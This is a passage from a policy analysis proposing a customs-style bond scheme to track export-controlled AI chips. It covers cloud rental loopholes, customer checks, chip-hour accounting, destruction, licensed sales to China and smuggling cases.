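Megaspeed, the Singaporean company with the missing processors, supplies Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), which carries an Associated Press report. Chinese customers may therefore have been using some of the 86,000 processors that Nvidia did find. The Commerce Department began investigating the company for possible export violations in 2024, and Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list in June 2025. Megaspeed was suspected of diverting hardware, not of renting it out, which was generally lawful.

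The Wall Street Journal described a longer chain of companies in November 2025. An American server maker sold machines containing about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, which installed them in Jakarta for a Shanghai start-up called INF Tech. In 2024, Reuters had found smaller cases in Chinese tender documents, in which universities and research institutes sought time on restricted chips in Amazon's cloud, often through a Chinese intermediary.

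### What US law covers

BIS reaffirmed in 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. There were exceptions for the most dangerous uses. In May 2025, BIS warned that a company might need a licence if it knew its chips would train models for Chinese weapons programmes or military intelligence.

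The November 2026 rule goes much further, but it still does not treat renting as an export. The licence requirement applies to the chip and depends on what the party sending or transferring it knows about the data centre's customers. In export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot escape the requirement simply by not asking. The rule covers "direct or indirect" access, and BIS will judge applications case by case.

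The rule applies only when the volume of computing is "significant", which BIS defines as more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, or a little over 300 of the newer B200s. Morrison Foerster explains that operators must add together the computing of data centres that share workloads as a single system, and that they may want to separate the computing they sell to Chinese customers from the rest.

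This limit applies to computing power, regardless of how long it is used. A customer could rent 700 H100s indefinitely and stay below the limit, and in about five and a half months would have used as many chip-hours as DeepSeek reported for V3. A customer could also rent 750 H100s from each of four unconnected data centres, for a total of 3,000 chips. None of the centres would reach the limit if they had no other Chinese customers.

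American data centres are a larger gap. The rule applies to exports and transfers abroad, so it does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026), the committee's chairman, Representative John Moolenaar, praises the rule as "an important step". He had already co-sponsored the Cloud Security Act, a bill aimed at cloud companies based in the United States. The bill would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

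The Remote Access Security Act would do more by extending export controls to remote access. Its sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, argued that existing controls let China "access our tech through the cloud". The House has passed the bill, according to ABC News, but it had not become law by mid-November 2026. A chip bond would have the same gap as the November rule if custody ended when a chip entered ordinary use in an American data centre.

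### What a cloud provider knows about its customers

The idea of making cloud companies check their customers comes from banking. In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a "know-your-customer" scheme for companies that rent out large amounts of computing power. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues expanded the role of these providers, who would secure the hardware, keep records, verify what customers told them and cut off those who broke the rules.

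Heim and colleagues read providers' privacy policies and interviewed companies of different sizes to find out what was feasible. The table combines their findings with information about the customer's owners and clients, which the November rule makes important.

| Question | What the provider normally has | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | Names, billing details, network addresses | The customer can fake much of this |
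| Who owns it? | The customer's own declaration | A front company can hide its parent |
| How many chips, for how long? | Billing records | The provider could falsify them |
| How hard did the chips work? | Power use and network traffic | The customer can disguise its activity, at some cost in speed |
| What was the work? | Nothing, without looking at code or data | Contracts usually forbid looking |
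| Who was the work for? | Nothing | The customer may be a reseller |

The provider's best information is on how many chip-hours each account used, which it knows almost exactly because it bills for them. It knows less about who owns the customer, although a determined provider can commission an investigation into the people who ultimately control the company, as banks do with risky clients.

Export rules mostly depend on who the customer is, so a provider can often apply them without knowing what its chips are computing. The exemption for commercial recommender systems is harder to apply because it depends on how the chips are used. A Chinese online shop could rent thousands of chips to recommend shoes and use them at night to train a language model, and the provider would have to distinguish the two uses without seeing the computation itself.

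A provider may be able to tell what kind of job a computer is running from measurements of its hardware. In experiments cited by Heim and colleagues, software used such measurements to identify which of ten kinds of AI model a computer was running, with 95 percent accuracy. But researchers had run most of the jobs themselves under controlled conditions, and nobody was trying to fool the software. When violations are rare, even a 5 percent error rate produces mostly false alarms. If 10 of 10,000 jobs broke the rules, a classifier that was right 95 percent of the time would catch nine or ten of them and wrongly flag about 500 others. A provider could use the classifier to decide whom to question, but could hardly prove a default with it.

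Subletting, the last row of the table, is the most serious problem for a bond. If a Singaporean company rents 10,000 chips and sublets them, the provider sees only one respectable tenant. The provider could require the tenant to name every client above a certain size, apply the same checks to them, and keep records that an inspector could examine. But the provider would then depend on a company it does not control, which may be two or three contracts away from the actual user.

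Heim and colleagues built their plan on a 2023 executive order under President Biden, which directed the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies identify foreign customers and report those training very large models. Commerce proposed detailed rules in January 2024 but had not finished them when President Trump revoked the order a year later. A similar requirement now exists as an export control, under which foreign data centres that serve companies from countries such as China and Russia must identify their end users, the Associated Press reports.

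The number of customers affected has also grown. Heim and colleagues argued that the burden would be light because only a few companies rent tens of thousands of chips to build the most advanced models. At a threshold of about 760 H100s, many more companies need checking.

### Making forbidden access a default

A custodian could account for its chips' time in much the same way as it accounts for the chips:

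available chip-hours = approved customers' use + the custodian's own use + idle and repair time

In the Johor example, 21.6 million chip-hours are available. Suppose the custodian's records show 17 million for approved customers, 1.5 million for its own work, and 2.8 million when chips were idle or under repair, a total of 21.3 million. The missing 300,000 chip-hours equal about 139 chips running for the whole 90 days, and the custodian would have to say who used them.

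A dishonest custodian might rent out chips and record them as idle. An inspector could check for this by comparing the records with the electricity bill, because a working H100 can draw 700 watts and an idle one uses a small fraction of that. The check is rough, since power use does not rise exactly in line with computing. It would expose a custodian that had rented out a quarter of its chips, but probably not one that had rented out a single rack.

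It is easy to decide what a custodian should owe for unexplained hours, because it controls its own records. It is harder when an approved customer turns out to have a hidden Chinese parent. A warehouse keeper is liable for stolen goods however clever the thief was, which is reasonable because the keeper chose the locks. If a cloud company were equally liable for every skilful forgery, few companies would sign the bond and few sureties would back them. But if the company were liable only when BIS could prove that it knew, BIS would again have to build a case against it.

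A workable compromise would leave the burden of proof with the custodian but let it meet that burden with paperwork. The custodian would need a file on each large customer, dated before access began, naming the customer's owners up to the ultimate parent and the source of payment. It would also have to cut off access within a day of learning that something was wrong. If it did both, it would owe nothing for having been deceived; otherwise it would be in default, even if nobody could prove it had known something was wrong.

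Customs law similarly requires duty-free shops to give "reasonable assurance" about goods they have sold. CBP can demand the return of goods that went to the wrong place, but that remedy wouldn't work for chip use because a chip-hour can't be returned once it has been used.

#### What a chip-hour should cost

When a crate goes missing from a customs warehouse, damages start from the value of the goods. If the same rule applied to forbidden use of chips, a custodian would owe the full price of each chip, about $34,000 in the Megaspeed case, whether a forbidden customer used it for an afternoon or a year. Spreading that price over the chip's working life would make the damages far too small, though it seems fairer. A chip running continuously for five years runs for 43,800 hours, so the custodian would owe about 78 cents for each hour of forbidden use.

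At that rate, damages for 21.6 million chip-hours come to about $17 million. If the customer paid rent of $2.50 per chip-hour, the custodian would have collected $54 million. After paying the damages in full, it would keep $37 million before running costs, so serving forbidden customers could still be profitable despite the bond.

Damages have to be set at more than the rent for the forbidden chip time, because BIS will not detect every breach. Rent is easier to establish than harm, since chip time has a market price and the custodian's invoices show the hours. The rent should be calculated at the market price, not the price the customer paid, or a custodian could invoice forbidden time at a low price and collect the rest elsewhere. What multiple of the rent to charge depends on the size of the bond and on what a surety will accept.

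#### What the logs would prove

For each rental, a log could record which chips the custodian assigned to which account, when access began and ended, and who paid. Together with attestation, the log could link an account to specific chips for a specific number of hours, but it could not show who was using the account. Network addresses help a little, but a user in Shenzhen can hide their location by connecting through a rented computer in Singapore.

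The custodian writes the log and has a reason to falsify it if something goes wrong. Sending a daily digital fingerprint of the records to the clearing house that compares the chip ledgers would prevent the custodian from rewriting the records after BIS started asking questions. The custodian could still make a false entry on the day itself, and to catch that, an auditor would need records that other companies keep, such as bank transfers and electricity bills. A custodian that could not produce a log for some hours would be in default for those hours, just as it would be for a missing chip.

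The clearing house could also add up each customer's use across all custodians. It would then see the company renting 750 chips from each of four data centres, which no single provider would. Heim and colleagues note that splitting work among providers resembles "structuring", which means breaking up bank deposits to avoid reporting limits, and that providers would need a secure way to share information to detect it. They expected the difficulty of finding more than ten large providers to deter most developers of the very largest models. But BIS's threshold is lower, and a customer can still do a lot of computing under it by splitting work among only four providers.

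### Confidential computing

Some chips, including the H100, can run a customer's work in a sealed mode that even the machine's owner cannot see into. Providers sell this as confidential computing. It protects the customer's trade secrets and model weights from the provider's staff and from a government that orders the provider to hand them over.

Nvidia's confidential computing mode makes it harder for a custodian to measure how a chip is used. Nvidia turns off performance counters in this mode because they can leak information about the work. These counters record how many instructions a chip has carried out, and Heim and colleagues suggest them as one of the tools for measuring use. The custodian could still count hours from its billing records and electricity meters, but it would learn less about what the chip did during them.

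The same technology could let a customer prove some facts about its work without revealing the rest. For example, the online shop could run an approved recommender program in the sealed area, and the chip would sign a statement that only this program had been running. BIS could then check the exemption without seeing the shop's data. Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that nobody had fully tested such methods in commercial use. The approved program would also need to be specific enough that the shop could not use it to train something else.

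Confidential computing cannot replace the customer's file. A chip can sign a statement about the software it runs, but it cannot identify who owns the company that rented it.

### Privacy, foreign law and cost

A foreign customer may reasonably worry that the US government will use a customs-style bond to read its data. As a reason for such distrust, Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 American authorities used foreign-intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give them access to at least 42,000 accounts. A bond would require far less information. The custodian would report the customer's name, owners and chip-hours without ever having to open the customer's files. But even those facts can be sensitive, because a competitor could infer from a sudden rise in chip-hours that a company was training a new model.

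The European Court of Justice has struck down two agreements for sending personal data to the United States, Safe Harbour and its replacement, Privacy Shield, because they failed to protect Europeans' privacy. Data-protection law mainly protects people, so a report that a German carmaker used two million chip-hours should cause little difficulty. The passports of the carmaker's directors are personal data, but the custodian could keep them in Europe and show them to an inspector there. Alternatively, providers could report to the customer's own government, which would share what it had agreed to share. Heim and colleagues suggest this for close allies.

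China would be less accommodating. Its Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official permission, so a Chinese parent company might be unable to supply the ownership documents even if it wanted to. The custodian would have to refuse chips to any customer that did not provide the documents.

The cost of investigating a customer's owners is easier to justify when the customer is large than when the provider is small. A company that rented 760 H100s for a year at $2.50 an hour would pay about $17 million, so a $20,000 investigation would add about 0.1 percent. For a student renting one chip for a weekend, the same investigation would cost far more than the rental. A bond could allow automated identity checks for such customers, as long as the clearing house added up their hours. A new cloud company with 2,000 chips would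 have few customers to investigate, but it would still need someone who could trace ownership through offshore companies.

Customers might also move to providers with looser rules. Heim and colleagues consider this a serious risk if one country acts alone. The risk is smaller if the bond begins at the factory, because the obligations would apply in whatever country the provider chose. Customers could avoid them only by using the millions of unbonded chips that already exist or chips from a maker outside the scheme.

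Replies of this kind do not answer the objection that the custodian profits from the customer it is supposed to refuse. Someone else can hold the second key to a server cage, but nobody has an equivalent key to the network connection. Heim and colleagues raise a similar concern about AI developers that are closely tied to their cloud providers, and recommend outside scrutiny and protection for whistleblowers. KAUST's practice of approving each project before its members get access would help if the approvers did not depend on the rent.

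### Custody or a licence to operate

The custodian does much more than a warehouse keeper, because it investigates its customers, meters their use and cuts some of them off. Its duties concern how it runs its business and continue for as long as it has customers. They are closer to the conditions of a licence to operate, such as a bank or a power company needs.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has granted permissions like this before. *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* created a status that let trusted data centres abroad receive controlled chips without a separate licence for each export if they met certain conditions. The rule relied on advance approval and the threat of losing it. Heim and colleagues also suggested licensing cloud providers, by analogy with operators of critical infrastructure.

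A financial guarantee can support such a licence. Most American states require companies that transfer money for the public to hold a licence and post a surety bond, and federal law requires those companies to check their customers. The bond backs a promise about conduct and is not considered a form of custody over banknotes. The state can close the business if it breaks the promise.

A chip scheme could use both instruments, but it would be better to keep them in separate bonds. An inspector can establish in an afternoon whether a server is missing, but it may take years of litigation to establish whether a customer in Singapore is secretly controlled by a parent company in Shenzhen, and a surety would charge more for that uncertainty. If one bond covered both, a custodian could delay payment for a missing server by arguing about who had been renting it. With separate bonds, BIS could collect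 for the server immediately and suspend the custodian's right to serve new customers while the dispute continued.

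## How the custodian's liability would end: export, destruction or domestic release

The bond has to state which events end the custodian's liability and what proof each one needs, so that BIS can collect for a missing server without years of argument. Goods leave a customs warehouse mainly by export, supervised destruction or domestic release, and chips could leave bonded custody in the same ways. But the customs paperwork for these exits would prove much less about a chip than about ordinary goods, and BIS would worry most about export, which is the exit that concerns CBP least.

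### Export

Duty is a tax on using foreign goods at home, so once the goods have gone abroad, CBP has no reason to care what the foreign buyer does with them. Section 113.55 of the customs regulations, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Cancellation of export bonds*, therefore lets CBP cancel an export bond on evidence that is mostly about whether the goods left the country.

| Document | What it would prove about a chip | How it could mislead |
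|---|---|---|
| Outward manifest or bill of lading | A shipper declared a crate for the voyage | The shipper can misdescribe the contents |
| Inspector's certificate of lading | An officer recorded the crate going aboard | The officer may not have opened it |
| Record of the ship's or vehicle's departure | The carrier left | It does not show what was on board |
| Foreign landing certificate | A foreign official recorded the crate's arrival | The chips can leave again the next day |

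Only the landing certificate is evidence that the goods arrived, and it is usually optional. The port director may ask for one when it seems necessary to protect the revenue, according to FindLaw's *Cancellation of export bonds*. An exporter that cannot produce the certificate may apply for a waiver and submit any other proof of landing it has.

A rule on duty refunds for exported aircraft requires a stricter certificate (eCFR). It must give the exact time of landing and describe the aircraft or parts in enough detail for officers to match them to the export papers. A revenue officer of the destination country must sign it, unless that country's embassy certifies that the country has no customs administration. The exporter has a year from CBP's request to file it. A chip bond could require a certificate with the same contents, listing chip identities instead of aircraft parts, but the deadline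 would need to be days rather than a year.

Criminals have often lied about exports from bond. In the 1990s, gangs took alcohol out of British bonded warehouses, supposedly for delivery elsewhere in the European Union, sold it untaxed in Britain and sent back receipts with forged stamps. The fraud cost the government hundreds of millions of pounds. In 2012, American prosecutors charged a San Diego customs broker and others in a case involving about $100 million of foreign goods. The paperwork showed the goods passing through to Mexico, but drivers had allegedly taken them to warehouses around Los Angeles.

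Those criminals wanted goods to stay in the country while the records showed an export, whereas chip smugglers want the goods to leave and only have to hide where they end up. If prosecutors are right about the Supermicro servers, the shipments reached Southeast Asia before the logistics firm repacked the servers for China, so a landing certificate would have been genuine.

Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, US export controls still apply to Nvidia's processors after they arrive in another country, even if they were made in Taiwan. BIS kept the rule's worldwide reach in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. The firm adds that companies that know of a forbidden use cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign products with only a small share of American content. A controlled chip therefore remains subject to US controls after it is built into a Malaysian server.

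This continuing control gives BIS grounds to punish the next holder, but without a bond, no one has promised to pay if the chips are diverted. If the bond ended when the ship sailed, it would not cover the part of the journey where smugglers usually divert chips. The exporter should therefore remain liable until the chips have arrived and another custodian has accepted liability for them.

Suppose a custodian in Texas sends 800 chips to a bonded data centre in Johor. The Johor custodian signs for the crates, installs the servers and has 30 days to get every chip to respond to a challenge from BIS. If 792 respond and pass a location check, the Texas custodian is no longer liable for those chips, but it remains liable for the other eight until somebody finds them, proves that they failed, or pays.

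Thirty days is long enough for a theft, but the Texas custodian would bear that risk, so it would want to choose its carrier and buyer carefully. It might also refuse to sell to a customer whose building was not ready. Today a seller often has the opposite incentive, because it books the revenue on delivery even if no one ever switches the machines on.

### Transfer to another custodian

The same handover would work between two custodians in one country. Customs already allows goods to move from one bonded warehouse to another without anyone paying duty.

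The receiving custodian's signature would be the main proof of the transfer. Someone could forge it, which BIS could prevent by requiring both custodians to confirm the transfer directly in the registry. The receiving custodian could also truthfully sign for chips that it planned to sell. Prosecutors describe Company-1 as a willing buyer of this kind, with real orders and false records of who would use the servers.

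Transferring chips to a dishonest recipient does not end liability for them, because the recipient becomes liable when it accepts them. If it sells them, it defaults and its surety owes the money. This works only if the recipient's bond has room for the new chips. A custodian with a bond sized for 1,000 chips should not be able to accept 20,000 and then disappear. The registry could refuse to record a transfer that exceeded the recipient's limit, which would leave the sender liable.

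Bankruptcy would force some transfers. Cloud companies such as CoreWeave have borrowed billions of dollars against their Nvidia chips, and a lender that repossesses them will want to sell quickly to the highest bidder. Under a bond, the lender could sell only to another custodian and would need a licensed company to hold the chips in the meantime. Lenders would probably charge more for these loans, because having fewer buyers would lower the price in a forced sale.

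### Licensed sales to China

A chip bond would also need a way to end the custodian's liability when the US government approves a sale, including a sale to China. Chinese technology companies are unlikely to take over the liability, because they would have to become custodians answerable to BIS. The United States has already tried another arrangement for these sales, in which the government takes a payment and imposes conditions.

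President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that the administration would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security put the export part of this policy into effect on 15 January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers chips already on sale in the United States with total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, but the newer B200 is much too fast to qualify.

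To get a case-by-case review, the exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order or take factory capacity from chips for American users. The exporter also has to describe the buyer's physical security and customer checks, confirm that the chips are not for military use, and list any remote users with ties to China, Russia, Iran or five other countries. A buyer that rents out the chips must not pass models trained on them to anyone the licence does not cover. If the exporter does not provide these certifications, BIS reviews the application with a presumption of denial.

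For each product, an exporter is also limited to sending China 50 percent of the processing performance it has shipped to American customers since launch. If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s to American users, it could send up to 500,000 to China. The limit grows only with American sales, so it stops growing once American customers move on to newer models.

An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the work there, and have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. To confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states, it may choose a representative sample from each batch instead of testing every chip. This would also be a good time to record every chip's identity, because a neutral party already has the shipment, but the rule does not require it.

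The testing requirement also allows the government to charge a tariff, because it brings the chips into the United States. Most come from factories in Taiwan, so they incur a 25 percent import duty before going to the laboratory and then to China. The duty on an H200 valued at $30,000 would be $7,500. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains why the government taxes the chips as imports. Chips for American data centres are exempt.

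The January policy reverses the normal customs treatment by charging for goods that are exported and exempting many that stay in the country. Under customs law, an importer normally owes no duty on goods that pass through a bonded warehouse and go abroad, and one that has already paid duty can often reclaim most of it on export.

The arrangement resembles release on payment in that a buyer can get previously forbidden goods once the government has its money. But an importer that pays the duty on machine parts has a right to take them and can resell them to anyone in the country, while a chip exporter that pays the tariff still needs a licence. A Chinese buyer also needs BIS's permission to transfer its H200s to another Chinese company, and the rule keeps a presumption of refusal for such transfers. The weakness is that neither the exporter nor the buyer has given any security for keeping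 this condition. The government collects the same $7,500 on a chip whether the buyer keeps it or passes it to a weapons laboratory.

#### How the sales have gone

Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved the sale of more than 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips that companies had asked to sell. The figures come from licensing records that Representative Brian Mast released in November, as described in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The buyers include Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. The committee also alleges that Nvidia's applications relied on possible smuggling fronts to help with its sales.

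EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the records date from 11 May and are labelled "Approved, not shipped". They list 75,000 Nvidia chips each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and 75,000 AMD chips each for subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent. The carmaker BYD received approval for 4,000.

In July, the Commerce Department's Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that "very few" H200s had shipped, Shepardson and Freifeld reported. China also required import licences, and the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August. Even then, China required each company to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

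That requirement is hard to meet under the American rule, because BIS reviews exports to China case by case but presumes refusal for a Chinese company's data centre in, for example, Malaysia. A data centre in Hong Kong might satisfy both governments, because Hong Kong is outside the mainland but American export rules treat it as part of China.

Nvidia's sales of these chips to China then rose to $2.4 billion in a single quarter, but on 17 November Colette Kress told investors that the company was no longer shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia also left Chinese data-centre sales out of its next forecast, according to Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026). At $27,000 to $34,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 70,000 to 90,000 chips, around a tenth of the number approved by May. The tariff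 on them would be about $600 million if CBP valued them at the selling price.

The policy has had some success in raising money but has done less to establish who holds the chips. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* summarises a New York Times investigation in which reporters visited the addresses of two approved buyers and found empty offices and receptionists who did not know the companies. The investigation also linked the companies' executives to suppliers under US sanctions for helping the Chinese military. The empty offices do not prove diversion, since a company can keep its servers elsewhere, but BIS had approved a recipient without knowing where to find it.

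For a licensed sale to China, a bond could keep the seller liable until every chip had arrived at a named data centre and answered a challenge there. BIS would then know that the chips had reached the right building, but not that they would stay. The seller could remain liable for a few more years, but few sellers would accept responsibility for a customer they could not inspect. It would be more honest to treat a licensed sale to China as a permanent release, and to approve it only if BIS could accept losing track of the chips.

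### Destruction

Customs rules on duty refunds count an article as destroyed once it has no commercial value. Broken AI chips often still have value because they can be repaired. In 2025, Reuters found about a dozen small companies in China that repaired banned Nvidia processors, including one that handled up to 500 a month. A chip that an American data centre has written off may need only a new memory module or to be reconnected to its board.

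Destroying an AI chip has to include destroying both the processor and the stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it in the same package. The stacks, each about a centimetre across, are valuable on their own and subject to export controls. A shredder that cuts the package into two-centimetre strips could ruin the processor but leave a memory stack whole. The US National Security Agency requires shredders for secret solid-state storage to produce particles of no more than 2 millimetres, and a chip bond could use the same limit.

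The secret key is fused into the processor, so shredding the processor destroys the key too. The maker should also revoke the chip's certificate on the day of destruction. If a chip recorded as destroyed later signed a reply to a challenge anywhere in the scheme, BIS would know that somebody had lied about the destruction or copied the key. Revocation would catch only the reuse of an identity inside the scheme, because a chip in a Chinese data centre would never face a challenge.

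#### Witnesses

American rules on controlled drugs offer a good model for witnessing the destruction of chips. When a pharmacy or manufacturer destroys its stock of a drug such as fentanyl, it must alter the drug so thoroughly that nobody can recover it for use, though the Drug Enforcement Administration does not prescribe a method. Two of its employees watch until this is complete, then sign an agency form that records the quantity, date, place and method.

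Hospitals follow a similar two-person practice for leftover doses, and nurses have stolen drugs by asking a busy colleague to sign for waste that the colleague never saw. The hospital is a victim of such theft, but a chip custodian might itself want a false certificate, so two of its own employees would not be enough. At least one witness should work for BIS, the surety or an independent inspector, and that witness should choose when to come.

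The witness also needs to know which chip is going into the shredder. This is easy for a working chip that has become obsolete. The chip signs a challenge to prove its identity, then a technician removes it and the witness watches it go in. A dead chip cannot sign, so the witness has to rely on a serial number printed on the package or board, and a smuggler can copy that number.

Suppose a custodian sells a working H100, worth about $34,000, and buys a burnt-out one from a scrap dealer for a few hundred dollars. It prints the sold chip's number on the dead one and reports a failure. The witness sees an H100 with the right number go into the shredder and signs a truthful statement saying so. The custodian is then no longer liable for the chip it sold.

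A maker's test equipment can sometimes read the identity fused into a chip even after the chip has stopped working normally. If it cannot, the custodian should have to produce the chip's last valid reply and its error logs from before the breakdown. A reported failure is more believable if the chip had logged memory errors for a week than if it had been replying normally the day before. Some chips do fail without warning, so a clean log should lead to a closer examination and not automatically to a default.

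#### How many chips fail

Few operators publish failure rates. One of the best-known figures, published by Meta in 2024, comes from a 54-day training run on 16,384 H100s. Faulty processors interrupted the run 148 times, and faults in their memory another 72 times. Over a full year, interruptions at that rate would equal about 6 percent of the number of chips for processor faults alone, or 9 percent with memory faults included. These rates probably overstate permanent failures, because a restart can revive some chips. They also come from one company using its chips very hard.

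At an illustrative annual failure rate of 5 percent, a site with 100,000 chips would have 5,000 failures a year, or about 20 every working day. Working replacements would cost $170 million a year at $34,000 each. The custodian could lock failed units in a sealed cage and destroy them once a month, about 417 at a time, because sending an inspector for each one would be impractical. If checking each unit took two minutes, two inspectors could finish a month's batch in a day.

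Most units under warranty would go back to the maker, and the custodian's liability would end when the repair centre signed for them. The maker would then have to prove that it had destroyed any chip it could not repair. Shredding would take place at only a few sites, where permanent inspectors would be affordable.

An unusually high failure rate would be a warning sign, but only for large thefts. Even if the true rate were known to be exactly 5 percent, chance would typically move the annual total by about 70 in either direction. A custodian could falsely report 70 extra chips, worth about $2.4 million, as failed without standing out. In practice the true rate would be uncertain, so the custodian could hide more. Statistics can help BIS decide where to send inspectors, but they cannot replace proof of what happened to each chip.

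### Theft, fire and loss in transit

Theft should not end the custodian's liability. Similarly, under customs law, an importer still owes duty on goods that are stolen from it. A police report proves only that the custodian reported a theft. If a report were enough to end liability, a custodian could sell its servers and then report them stolen.

Under section 113.55, an exporter can also have its bond cancelled by paying the liquidated damages. This makes sense for whisky, because the government's aim was to collect money. If a chip custodian could end its liability the same way, paying the damages would become a way to buy a chip without an export licence. Payment should end the surety's debt for a missing chip, but the chip should stay on the missing list, and the custodian should still have to help look for it. BIS could still prosecute a custodian that had taken part in diverting the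 chip.

Customs law is more lenient about accidents. CBP can cancel or refund the duty on goods lost to fire or another casualty in a bonded warehouse, given satisfactory proof of the loss. Data centres face the same risk. In 2021, a fire destroyed one of the French company OVHcloud's data centre buildings in Strasbourg. It would be harsh to make a custodian pay damages for chips known to have been destroyed in such a fire.

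A custodian could also use a fire to explain the absence of chips it had already sold. Daily attestation would help, because BIS could see which chips had attested in the hours before the fire. The custodian would then have to preserve the wreckage until an inspector had counted the remains. If 1,000 chips had attested that morning and the inspector found parts of 940, the other 60 might have burned beyond recognition or been secretly removed. The custodian could reasonably remain liable for those 60 and insure against that risk.

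Losses in transit can leave no remains. If a cargo aircraft crashes into the sea, the best available evidence is a sealed crate, a list of chips that responded just before packing, and the airline's record of loading the crate. BIS could accept that evidence because a smuggler cannot easily arrange a plane crash. It should not extend the same trust to a report that a container fell off a lorry, which is easier to fake.

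### Domestic release

Once an importer pays the duty on a crate of machine parts, CBP has no further interest in them. The importer can use, sell or store them.

Selling a controlled chip to an American company normally requires no export licence, which makes domestic purchases attractive to smugglers. In the Operation Gatekeeper case, a Texas company called Hao Global bought H100s and H200s from a North Carolina supplier, according to *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal 2026). The company and its owner have pleaded guilty. In October 2026, prosecutors charged Greg Lui of Earthmade Computer in Los Angeles over $300 million of servers that allegedly went to China through Kuala Lumpur. An ordinary domestic sale would have ended a customs-style bond before any of these chips left the country.

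One remedy would be to release chips only to American buyers who promise to respond to checks and either keep the chips or resell them only to someone who has made the same promise. This would technically be a transfer rather than a release, because the chips would stay in the scheme until they were exported to another custodian or destroyed.

It would also greatly extend government control over ordinary American businesses. Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, and its owners include universities and small companies with a single server. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may not have the authority to do this alone. BIS cites a 2018 law that lets it regulate exports, re-exports and "transfers (in-country)", but in export law those are transfers within a foreign country. A duty on an American owner who never exports anything would probably need a new act of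 Congress.

The burden on small buyers could be lighter. A laboratory with one eight-chip server might only have to register it and answer an automatic monthly check, with no surety or inspections. But smugglers could get round any threshold by splitting their purchases among front companies. In the Janford case, prosecutors say the defendants exported 400 of Nvidia's A100s. If buyers of up to 64 chips needed no surety, smugglers could have bought that many through seven front companies. With a limit of eight chips, they would have needed 50 companies, which would be much harder to organise and easier to notice.

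The other possibility is to release chips without conditions once they are obsolete. The five-year customs limit on storage is meant to stop importers from putting off duty indefinitely, but BIS would want chips to stay in custody until they no longer mattered.

Five years would be a poor automatic limit. Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020, and the Janford defendants were allegedly still smuggling it more than four years later, when two newer generations were on sale. Old chips are slower and use more electricity for the same work, but a buyer who cannot get new ones may not mind. Rahman found that older models are also useful for large clusters that a developer wants to keep hidden.

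BIS could instead link release to progress in the market, for example by releasing a chip model once makers were selling a chip ten times as fast. On BIS's measure, performance rose about sevenfold between the A100 in 2020 and the B200 at the end of 2024. At that pace a tenfold gain takes between five and six years, so many chips would wear out or be scrapped at about the time they were released. The test is flawed because ten old chips can do much of the work of one new chip. BIS could therefore also check what smugglers were paying, since they could not profit from a model that sold for no more in Shenzhen than in Singapore.

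Custodians would lose money on resale if the rules limited who could buy their chips. Cloud companies often sell their older chips second-hand, and having fewer potential buyers would lower the price. If the price fell by $1,000 per chip, a site with 100,000 chips would lose $100 million when it replaced them, quite possibly more than it had spent on record-keeping and inspections over the chips' working lives.

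Even so, it is safer to start by releasing chips only to bound holders, with free release for models that have passed the test for obsolescence. BIS can loosen this rule later if it proves too expensive, but it would struggle to tighten a looser one, because a chip that had left the scheme would have no custodian to bring it back.

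## How large the bond must be, and who could stand behind it

A custodian defaults if it can neither produce a chip nor prove that it left with approval, and the bond must specify how much the custodian then owes. Under paragraph (j) of the customs custodial bond conditions in the eCFR, a custodian that breaks its main promises owes the value of the goods involved, or three times their value if they are restricted, prohibited or alcoholic. CBP decides the quantity and the value, normally starting from the price the importer paid.

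A warehouse keeper who loses $1,000,000 of machine parts owes $1,000,000, and one who loses $1,000,000 of whisky owes $3,000,000. These damages do not depend on the duty, so the keeper has a reason to obey the rules even when the duty is low. A chip bond would need to give the chips' custodian the same incentive.

Controlled chips might not qualify for the triple rate under the current clause. Customs mostly uses "restricted" for goods whose import is limited, and anyone may import an H100 into the United States. A chip bond would have to name the chips and set the multiple itself. It could still base damages on the original price, so they wouldn't fall with the chip's resale value.

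If a default involves no goods, the clause sets damages at $1,000. In a chip bond, that would give a custodian that had sold 100 chips a strong reason not to file its inventory, since it would owe $1,000 for not filing but several million dollars if the inventory showed the chips were missing. After a short grace period, BIS should be able to treat every chip on an overdue inventory as missing.

### Liability and the bond amount

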